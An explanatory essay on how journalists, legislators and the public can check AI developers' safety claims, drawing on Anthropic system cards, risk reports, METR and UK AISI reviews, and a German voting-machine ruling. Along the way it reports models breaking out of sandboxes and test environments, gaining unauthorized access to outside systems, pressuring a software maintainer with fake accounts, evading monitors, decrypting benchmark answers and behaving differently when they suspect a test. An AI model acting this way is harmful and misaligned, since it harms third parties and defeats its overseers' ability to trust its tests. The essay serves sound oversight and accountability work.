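# How people without technical expertise can check claims about AI safety

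## What a safety claim is and what it means to check one

Companies that build artificial intelligence publish statements about how safe their systems are. Most people who read those statements, or who live with the systems, lack the training to judge the evidence behind them, but they can still check some of the statements. On September 1, 2026, the American company Anthropic published a document of more than 200 pages about two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. On the second page of this document, its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote of the risk that the model might act against its developer's intentions, "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low."

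What could a reporter do with that by six o'clock?

A reporter can't find out whether the claim is true, because it gives no number or time span, so almost nothing short of a catastrophe would count against it. But the reporter can read the reasons for the rating, which are on pages 43 and 44 in fairly plain English. Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain after disclosures of incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests, although it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation." A reporter needs no technical help to notice that the rating went up while the argument behind it didn't change, or to ask Anthropic what would change the rating again.

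The reporter could also read the longer document that the rating comes from. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, presents its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to act without anyone noticing). Most of the press led with the rating, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* used Section 4 to report an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters meant to stop a model helping anyone build a biological weapon. This was good checking, but it depended on Anthropic having written about the gap.

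### The terms

An AI model is a program that gets its behavior from training on large amounts of data, unlike ordinary software, which follows instructions a programmer wrote. Nobody can read a model and see what it will do, so developers have to test it.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety claim as a published assertion about the safety or controllability of a highly capable general-purpose model, or about how well its developer has reduced the risks to society. The assertion must also be likely to inform governance, technical standards or purchasing. The paper distinguishes such claims from plain test results. A score on a general-knowledge test becomes a safety claim when someone uses it to argue that the model is fit for release, falls below some danger threshold, or has adequate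 protections around it. Anthropic's sentence about "low" risk clearly meets this definition. Statements about a company's own conduct, such as how it tests before release, are a related kind of claim.

Most of these claims appear in three kinds of document. In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which dangers it will test for, when a model counts as dangerous, and what it will do then. Anthropic's framework, for example, has a threshold called CB-2 for a model that could replace the few experts able to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Twelve leading companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues. A system card comes out with each model and covers that model's tests and safeguards. A risk report follows its own schedule and covers all of a company's models. Anthropic's August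 report covers only the period up to July 15, so it predates the model in the September system card.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and fixed scoring, so people can compare results. On a virology benchmark in the September card, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail to find its faults. Anthropic had specialists develop weapons scenarios with the model and rate how much it helped, from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, and a third expert rated it 0.

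In an audit, an outside party examines a company's claims using information the public cannot see. Most of the material in a system card does not come from audits. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and says so in the card.

### Who the non-experts are

A non-expert is someone who cannot assess the technical evidence without help. This includes nearly everyone, even many people with doctorates in other fields, and covers groups with very different powers.

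Journalists have sources, somewhere to publish, and anywhere from an afternoon to half a year to work on a story. An engineer can explain a technical passage that the reporter doesn't understand, and an employee who disagrees with the passage can provide evidence that the document left out. Because journalists can publish what they find, the company has a reason to answer their questions.

Legislators can compel documents and testimony. Anthropic regards many of its best indicators of how fast AI is accelerating the company's research as sensitive, and it redacted them from the public risk report. A committee with subpoena power can demand the redacted pages, which a reporter can only request, and can question the person who wrote them under oath, but it has to know which pages to ask for.

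Many members of the public can test the product themselves. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Its August report also covers an internal model that it has no plans to release. The public therefore can't try some of what the company rates "low". Having many users helps because the worst behavior is rare. Monitoring inside Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 doing things like working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered. If that rate held elsewhere, a person who reads twenty responses a day would see one case every 500 days or more, on average. A million such people would see up to 2,000 cases a day in total, but that would help only if they recognized the cases and someone collected their reports.

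### Checking, delegating and trusting

In a direct check, the person with the doubt sees or produces the evidence that settles it, as when a shopper weighs a bag of flour to see whether it holds a kilogram. In a delegated check, someone else examines the evidence, as when a house buyer relies on a surveyor to inspect the roof. The buyer may know nothing about roofs but can ask who is paying the surveyor and whether the surveyor saw the roof up close. Someone who follows a stranger's directions to the station without checking them is trusting the stranger.

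Flying is harder to classify as trust or checking. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, observe that people trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity. Few passengers have ever looked into those institutions, so they are trusting when they fly. But other people did the checking, and a curious passenger could find out who they were.

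All three occur with AI. Anyone can ask Fable 5.1 for something that Anthropic says it will refuse and see what happens, though one refusal does not show much about the next thousand requests. Someone who repeats the word "low" from the system card is relying on trust. An example of delegation is relying on METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, and here it matters who saw what. The September card describes METR's testing as consistent with Anthropic's view in the same paragraph as the sentence about catastrophic harm, so a hurried reader could easily think METR had endorsed that sentence. But METR had tested how well the model does AI research, which is a separate question, and it noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

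METR's review of the misalignment rating itself came seven weeks after the card. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, that the review is "relatively lightweight," and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A non-expert can understand these disclosures and use them to judge roughly how much weight to give the review. Such reviews do not always favor the company. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was "very low." METR had access to some non-public material and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

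### What any check needs

A check needs a precise claim, access to the evidence, enough skill to understand it, and someone who takes the time to look. The check fails if any one of these is missing.

A claim can include a figure and still be imprecise. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2, its model of November 2026, scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that it is being tested, in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests. A reader who posts as cheema worked through the definitions behind that figure and complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the wording still leaves it unclear how common the awareness was. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz raised a similar problem with the model's biology results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agreed that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but asked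 what higher number would have crossed it. A claim's scope can also be unclear. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April, Anthropic amended it to clarify that its red-teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

Some claims are precise, but outsiders can't check them on their own. Anthropic has an internal test called CoBench, in which a model must diagnose engineering problems that the company's own staff once solved, and it has stated that a model able to replace its researchers should score at least 85%. But the test consists of snapshots of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages, so outsiders can't run it unless the company gives them access. There are honest reasons for keeping such material private. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, a later essay by Miles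 Brundage, the lead author of the 2020 report, argues that the information needed to show that a system is harmless may itself compromise security, privacy or trade secrets.

Some evidence is easy to read but hard for most people to evaluate. One test in the September card measures how often a model completes a hidden task without being caught by a second model that monitors it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time in one setting and 13.9% in another. An earlier model, tested against the older monitor in use at the time, succeeded 15% of the time in both. Anthropic concludes that the new model is not significantly better at undermining its oversight. A legislator could copy these numbers correctly and still not know whether that conclusion is right, because it depends on whether the two monitors make for a fair comparison.

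Even an easy check requires someone to do it. Anthropic published an earlier system card, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Its summary gave alignment risk as "low," but the section on that risk said "very low." The claim was clear and the evidence was in the same file, so finding the mistake took only reading. According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company corrected the summary on June 25, 16 days later.

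### "Verifiable claims" since 2020

The fullest early discussion of how AI companies could make statements that others can check is an April 2020 report by Brundage and 58 co-authors from universities, companies and research institutes. By then, more than 80 AI organizations had published principles of good conduct, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders had little way to tell whether a company was following its own. Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, which they defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear." They asked for evidence that makes a claim more or less likely, not for mathematical proof.

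They recommended ten mechanisms under three headings:

- Institutional: third-party auditing, red-teaming, bounties for people who find bias or safety faults, and the sharing of incidents.
- Software: audit trails (records of how a system was built and used), interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and methods of machine learning that protect privacy.
- Hardware: secure chips, exact measurement of the computing power a project uses, and computing power for academics.

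OpenAI, where several of the authors worked, said at the time that it would look to adopt several of these mechanisms. Its summary illustrated the need for them with questions that a user, a regulator, an academic and a rival developer might ask. Most of the mechanisms produce evidence for specialists, but a bounty comes closest to being open to anyone with the product and some persistence.

By late 2026 the institutional mechanisms all exist in some form. Anthropic routinely does red-teaming and runs a bug bounty, and outside auditing has begun. Companies also shared incidents that summer. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published July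 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case and explains that the search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed some relevant ones, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR.

Anthropic next scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. So records of the kind Brundage and colleagues wanted do exist, but the company holds them and did the searching. Interpretability has moved from research into system cards, where it supplied the 43% figure that cheema could not pin down. Laws now set thresholds for computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models uses a threshold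 of 10²⁶. Nvidia sells AI chips with secure enclaves, which can help prove what program ran on them, and the US National Science Foundation began a pilot program in 2024 that gives academics computing time.

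## Kinds of safety claim and the evidence that would settle each

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and rated the risk of unsafe behavior from it in high-stakes settings as low. It also published a result that sounds much more exact, from tests in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) whose barriers it had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the model used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The June model, Mythos 5, did so in 39%.

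A reader who doubts the 3.1% can ask Anthropic how many scenarios there were and what counted as a case, but has nothing to count when the claim is just "low". So it helps to work out what kind of claim a company is making before trying to check it. Anthropic made all five kinds of claim below about Mythos 5.2. The first example comes from its release announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the rest from its safety testing.

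| Kind of claim | Example from Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| What the company did or promised | Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programs |
| Presence claim | In biology work the model shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" |
| Measured rate | The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios |
| Absence claim | The model has not reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare weapons experts |
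| Verdict on overall risk | The risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes settings is low |

### What the company did or promised

Non-experts do best with claims about a company's conduct, because the evidence consists of records and witnesses. A biomedical lab that wants access to Mythos can apply and see whether the access program exists. It is harder to check the claim that Anthropic vets applicants properly. A reporter might refute it by finding one customer who got in without any vetting. To confirm it, an auditor whom Anthropic lets in or a committee with subpoena power would have to go through the applications.

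A promise also needs wording that lets people agree on whether the company kept it. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe two promises in the April 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework. The first was to give outside reviewers a private version of its risk reports. METR later stated that it had reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so readers have a recipient's word that Anthropic shared it. The second was to keep redactions in the public version to a minimum. A company could defend almost any amount of redaction as the minimum, because nobody can tell whether a redaction was necessary without seeing the text it hides.

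Proof that a company kept a promise is only weak evidence that its model is safe. Anthropic could run every test it promised, on time, and still release a dangerous model.

### Presence claims

One good example establishes a presence claim, which says that a model can behave in a certain way. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute reported that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. One such run would have been enough to show that Mythos 5 can behave like this, without any statistics.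 A reporter can check the account by calling the maintainer.

The example has to match the claim, though. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. So the runs don't show that a member of the public could get the same behavior from Fable 5, the version with safeguards.

A presence claim is harder to refute. A thousand failed attempts to repeat the behavior may only mean that it is rare. A closer look at the original example can cast more doubt on the claim. For example, the BrowseComp benchmark tests how well models find obscure information on the web, but Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted the test's answers. An answer obtained that way is not evidence of skill at searching, although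 it is evidence of another skill that may matter more for safety. The score alone wouldn't reveal this, so it's worth asking for the transcript.

A company that admits a fault usually deserves some belief because the admission goes against its interests, but in biology, admitting a model's faults can help the company. The "failures of judgment" in the table sound like a confession, but they also support Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.2 can't replace a weapons expert. Evidence that the model is useful would count against Anthropic here, and the company published some of that too. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one biology trial and 14 of 16 in another said they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. A comparison with similar people working without the model would be better evidence than these opinions.

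### Measured rates

To check the 3.1% figure, an outsider would need the number of scenarios, the number of cases, the rule for what counted as a case, and the scenarios themselves. They would have to rerun the test to confirm it fully. Few journalists could do that, but any of them can do some arithmetic on the comparisons.

The drop from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is so large that even a small test would show it. With 50 scenarios per model, there would be 19 or 20 cases for the first and one or two for the second. But Pogorelec also gives a rate of 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 scenarios per model to tell 3.1% from 3.3% with 95% confidence. Unless the test was that big, the two models tied, and the result wouldn't support a headline calling Mythos 5.2 the safer of the two.

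A rate measured from a small sample is also imprecise. AISI's nine runs out of 43 come to 21%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

Even if it is accurate, the 3.1% rate does not show how often the model goes where it shouldn't in ordinary working sessions, because Anthropic chose the test situations and weakened the sandbox on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges this in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which it published four days after the release. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built."

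Outsiders seldom get what they would need to check such a score. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a developer whose model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a well-known test set. A checker would want the prompts, the procedure for judging the answers, the exact version of the model and the scoring rules. The developer typically withholds the prompts and leaves out the instructions given to the people who rated the answers.

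Companies sometimes put a rate next to a claim of a different kind. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers the model's safeguards as strong as those of the previous model. Regular users might well notice the drop in blocked requests. The claim about safeguards means that dangerous requests get through no more often than before, and ordinary use won't reveal whether that is true.

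### Absence claims

A single counterexample refutes a claim that an AI system never fails in a particular way. Good results can't prove the claim, no matter how many there are, but anyone with a calculator can use them to work out an upper limit on how often the failure happens.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The ceiling is therefore the value of *p* at which

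(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean trials, the ceiling on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about once in 20 attempts. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence takes 3,000 clean trials, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the use. Even after 300 clean trials, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day could still be failing in 1% of them, or 10,000 times a day.

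A small study with no successes can rule out only high success rates. In the biology trials of Mythos 5.2, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Even if all 32 places in the two trials counted as separate attempts, no successes would rule out only success rates above about 9%. The participants worked in teams, so there were fewer attempts and the limit is higher. Anthropic had other evidence about biology, but Mowshowitz, who accepts its decision on CB-2, isn't convinced that this method will give warning before a model crosses the threshold.

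The formula also depends on conditions that a non-expert can ask about:

- The trials have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions may be worth little more than ten trials, and ten clean trials rule out only rates above 26%.
- They have to resemble real use. A person trying to get weapons advice won't pick requests at random, and will keep rephrasing until something works.
- The tester has to notice the failures. If the scoring software catches only half of them, the ceiling doubles.

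That last condition matters even for a large search. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the four hacking incidents it knew about. A filter first picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those.

This absence claim covers a fixed set of records, so a perfect search could settle it. The actual search relied on the filter and on a Claude model's judgment of what Claude models had done. It found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but by the same arithmetic, four successes in four trials rule out only miss rates above about 53%.

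### When the model suspects a test

The arithmetic assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends. If a model behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested, it could pass three million trials as easily as 300, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests by detecting them.

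If a model completes 300 trials without a failure but suspects a test in 96% of them, only 12 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Twelve trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 22%. The evidence is even weaker if the model sometimes suspects a test without saying so.

It is also a worst case, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. The evidence on how often suspicion changes behavior is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." to the top of the prompt, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference with Fable 5.1, where the rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple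 of days, the comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls it all very tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. Here the gap was reversed, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

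These findings may be more consistent than they seem. The line that peralice added announced a test and also revealed what the test measured. If the second disclosure was what changed the behavior, testers should worry more about whether a model has guessed what a test measures than about whether it suspects a test.

Anthropic's 43% for Mythos 5.2, which cheema found hard to interpret, is not directly comparable to AISI's 96% because the two figures measure different things. AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic's scale is meant to count only transcripts in which the model's awareness of a test is connected to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.1 scored 35% on that scale. Cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

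That omission matters for the sandbox result. The 3.1% figure understates the rate in real use if Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, but may overstate it if the model is like OpenAI's. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic accepts that the model's suspicions make its real-world behavior harder to predict. A reporter could ask the company for the rate in scenarios where the model showed no sign of suspecting a test.

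A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Records of real use partly avoid this problem because real use gives fewer signs of a test, though the model may still treat it as one. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. But the company usually holds the records, so most outsiders have to rely on someone else to read them.

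### Hidden objectives

Some researchers think that behavioral tests can't establish certain absence claims at all, however many trials there are. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make this case about hidden objectives, meaning goals that a model pursues without showing them. Their argument runs like this:

1. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't slip out of human control, and can't do catastrophic harm.
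2. Behavioral tests, including red-teaming, record only what a model does and writes.
3. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.
4. So the record can't show which of the two models the tester has.
5. To tell them apart, someone has to examine the inside of the model, and outside evaluators rarely have the access to do so.

The argument depends mostly on how well a model can hide its objectives. If it hides them perfectly, the conclusion follows, and the 3/*n* rule is useless because the failure will never appear in a trial. If it sometimes fails to hide them, more tests give more chances to catch it, and a long clean record is some evidence that there is nothing to find. Seth and Sankarapu rate behavioral evidence about hidden objectives as weak, the lowest grade on their four-point scale, which has no grade for worthless evidence.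 Their case is strong against a company that says its tests have *verified* the absence of hidden objectives, but weaker against one that says its tests make hidden objectives less likely.

Governments' demands are also weaker than the argument implies. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and other policy instruments by the kind of access each one's evidence would require. They acknowledge that a company may formally comply with a law through its own paperwork even when no outsider could check the underlying claim. One of their examples is California, where the governor vetoed SB-1047, a bill that would have required a third party to judge a model's safety. Its replacement, SB-53, still deals with catastrophic risk but relies on disclosure and incident reports.

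They concede that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrower claims with moderate stakes, such as claims about demographic bias, robustness to specified problems, and narrow limits on what a model can do. They also consider behavioral evidence sufficient to show that a model *has* a capability. So their argument doesn't undermine AISI's finding about Mythos 5, or the 3.1% figure, unless that figure is used to make a claim about the model's hidden goals.

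Methods for inspecting a model's internals are immature. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, and some of the more ambitious tools do worse than simple ones on practical tasks. But in one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

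Even that detector would be hard to use on a large scale. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, it would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly 99 in 100 alarms would be false.

For now, a non-expert who wants to know whether a model has hidden objectives has to rely on someone else to check, and should ask whether they examined the model's internals, only its behavior, or neither. METR, for example, based its review of Anthropic's August misalignment rating on the company's report.

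### Verdicts on overall risk

Nobody can observe that a risk is low. A system with a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have a nine in ten chance of getting through its first year without one. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks company claims are generally too vague to verify, and "low" is a good example. But a reader can check whether the reasons given for calling a risk low are strong enough to support that claim.

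Anthropic gives its fullest reasoning about misalignment in its August risk report, which predates Mythos 5.2. It claims there that severe misalignment across a model's behavior, of a kind the company doesn't know about, is "very unlikely." Its four supporting claims are all weaker than that conclusion. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely," and two are that it is "somewhat unlikely."

This can be legitimate, because several reasons for doubt together are stronger than any one alone, but only if they are independent. One of Anthropic's reasons is its alignment assessment of the models, and another is its experience with earlier models. If models can hide their faults during testing, both could be wrong at once. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The headings on the contents page show all of this, and a legislator's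 aide could use them to work out in ten minutes how to ask which of the four reasons would still hold if the models were hiding something.

Stanford University's guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), suggests a similar test for any claim about an AI system. The reader asks what the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. The sandbox result supports the claim that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of this weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. It isn't enough to show that Mythos 5.2 poses little risk, because that also depends on what else the model can do, who uses it, what safeguards surround it, and whether it behaves the same outside the test. A company may have good evidence on all of those, but it has to present that evidence too.

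Informed readers can still disagree. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 but objects to Anthropic's decision on the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions by the company turn out well, but that close calls are ultimately "a function of vibes." A company could make such calls easier to check by stating beforehand which result would change its mind.

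### How many published claims are checkable

*From Claim to Check*, a 2026 paper by Chaudhury and a co-author, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers. It asked whether an outsider could validate each claim using only what the developer had released with it. About 13 claims (21%) passed. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the setting in which the developer ran the test.

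The study is small, with about five claims per developer, and Chaudhury presents it as a proof of concept. The claims concern performance and reliability as well as safety, and the grades come from a rubric that Chaudhury designed for the study. Even when a claim passed, a non-expert might be unable to check it, because checking takes the skill to use the materials as well as access to them.

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded 412 claims on a three-point scale based on policy principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The claims came from 68 model cards (short documents that describe a model) on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that benchmarks language models. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the worst ratings, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

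Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% around the overall figure of 38.1%. The range accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for the possibility that another grader would have been stricter. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so the sample may also not represent the largest companies well. The 38.1% isn't comparable with Chaudhury's 21%, because Mahule asked how well a document supports its claims and Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could check them. A claim may also be true even if the document doesn't support it.

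Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest why safety claims might do badly. In most of machine learning, they argue, researchers expect more disclosure when a result matters more. In AI safety the reverse tends to be true, which they call an "evidential inversion." Outsiders can usually get the code, model and test images for a standard image-recognition result, and often the questions for a general-knowledge benchmark. For a safety test they typically get one summary figure, for a red-team exercise on weapons a few paragraphs, and for a conclusion about overall risk almost nothing they could trace to a method. Vishwarupe and colleagues based this ranking on their own judgment, drawing partly on published assessments of companies' transparency. They did not count claims as Mahule did.

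Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that qualified reviewers see material in confidence when it is too dangerous to publish. They think company secrecy is only part of the reason outsiders can't verify safety claims. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report and an updated risk assessment. AISI and another British research group published their own evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the claims about the model's safety, even though Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative kind of disclosure currently observable.

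## Checking without special knowledge: what elections show

Even when an AI company cooperates, most people have to rely on specialists to tell them whether its safety claims hold up. Germany's constitutional court set a strict standard for elections in 2009, when it ruled that voters must not have to rely on specialists to check a count done by computer. American researchers have since measured how often voters check a machine's work when they have the chance.

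### What the German court required

About two million people in five German states voted in the 2005 federal election on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored every vote on an electronic memory module, kept no paper copy, and counted the votes. Germany's national measurement institute had tested sample machines, and the interior ministry had approved them. The ministry refused to release the test reports to the public, citing Nedap's trade secrets.

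Two people challenged the election. On March 3, 2009, the constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2009), ruled that using these machines had violated the constitution. It didn't find that they had miscounted anything. It reached its ruling in five steps:

1. The constitution makes elections public. People must be able to examine every essential step, unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception.
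2. Elections hand power to parliament and are the joint concern of all citizens. Each citizen must therefore be able to follow and verify the central steps without special technical knowledge.
3. A voting computer does its calculations out of sight. Most people can't recognize an error in its software, and one error can affect every machine that runs it.
4. So voters must be able to check that the machine has recorded their vote correctly, at least as the basis for a later recount. A confirmation on the screen isn't enough, because the voter would still be relying on the machine.
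5. The Nedap machines gave nobody a way to do this. Poll workers could see that a machine had registered the right number of votes, but not whether it had registered the right votes.

The interior ministry had objected that public elections couldn't mean letting anyone verify every technical detail. The court required only that citizens have a way to check the machine's work without relying on it, so they wouldn't need to understand how it worked.

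The court also rejected every substitute it considered for a citizen's own check. Official certification isn't enough, because well-founded trust requires that citizens can verify the election themselves. Seals, secure storage and criminal penalties for fraud aren't enough either. Publishing the test reports, or even the source code (the program as its programmers wrote it), does little to help, because only specialists can evaluate this material and it concerns a stage long before the vote. By that standard, a 200-page system card can't replace a check that readers can make themselves.

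The right has exceptions. The court accepts postal voting, even though nobody can watch a voter fill in a ballot at home, because it lets more people take part. Officials may also do some preparatory work out of public view. The government's side pointed out that machines prevent spoiled ballots and counting mistakes, but the court held that this couldn't justify giving up verification altogether. Ballot secrecy and a faster result couldn't justify it either, and German officials usually had a preliminary result within hours anyway.

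Paper records could solve this problem. A voting machine could print each vote for the voter to check before casting it, and keep the printout for a recount. Alternatively, voters could mark paper ballots that a scanner would count. The court left open whether other technologies would also work.

The court let the 2005 result stand because it saw no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated, and because it gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in place.

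### Which reasons apply beyond elections

Much of this argument is about political power. Parliament gets its authority from voters, so voters need good reason to trust the election that grants it. Nobody's right to govern depends on a chatbot. The court also relied on the rule of law, which requires the state to use its power openly. That reason could apply to an AI system that a government uses to decide benefit claims, but it wouldn't apply to a private company's product.

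The court's technical reasons apply to more than voting computers. Software's workings are hidden, one fault can affect every copy, and someone who tampers with the software may do a lot of damage with little effort. The court contrasted this with paper ballots, where large-scale fraud takes considerable work and carries a high risk of discovery. An AI model with millions of users has the same weaknesses as the voting computers, and so does aircraft software, which passengers leave to specialists to check. The technical reasons show that somebody has to check carefully, but the court needed its political reasons to conclude that ordinary citizens must be able to do so.

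The court didn't discuss another difference between aircraft and voting machines, which is how visible their failures are. People find out when a plane's software fails badly, but if a voting machine moves 3% of the votes to another party, the result looks like any other election result. People can judge an airline partly by its record, but a record is much less useful when failures don't show. AI systems can fail in both ways. Someone will soon notice if a chatbot gives out a wrong phone number, while a model with a hidden objective might run for years undetected. The case for evidence that the public can check is therefore strongest for hidden faults, which are also the hardest for anyone to test for.

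A government that certifies voting machines may lose an election that uses them, and a company that tests its own AI model earns money by releasing it. Both have a stake in the result, so the public has reason to want a check that the tester doesn't control. An independent auditor could also provide that check, so self-interest is a reason for outside checking, but not for requiring that everyone be able to do it.

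### Whether voters look

Many American voters use ballot-marking devices, touchscreen computers that print a paper ballot. The voter can read the printout before a scanner counts it, much as the German court suggested. If the device prints the wrong name, only the voter can notice.

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) tested how often voters notice errors on their printed ballots. They set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using voting machines they had bought on eBay and modified so that every printed ballot had an error in one of its 13 contests. The 241 participants thought they were trying out a new kind of machine. Of the 91 who got no special help, about 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and six (6.6%) told a poll worker that something was wrong.

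Twelve participants in the whole study wrote that they would be comfortable only with a paper ballot, or that the paper trail reassured them. Only three of the twelve had noticed that their own paper was wrong.

Bernhard and colleagues also tried several ways of getting people to check:

| What voters got | Number of voters | Share who reported the error |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 91 | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 6.7% |
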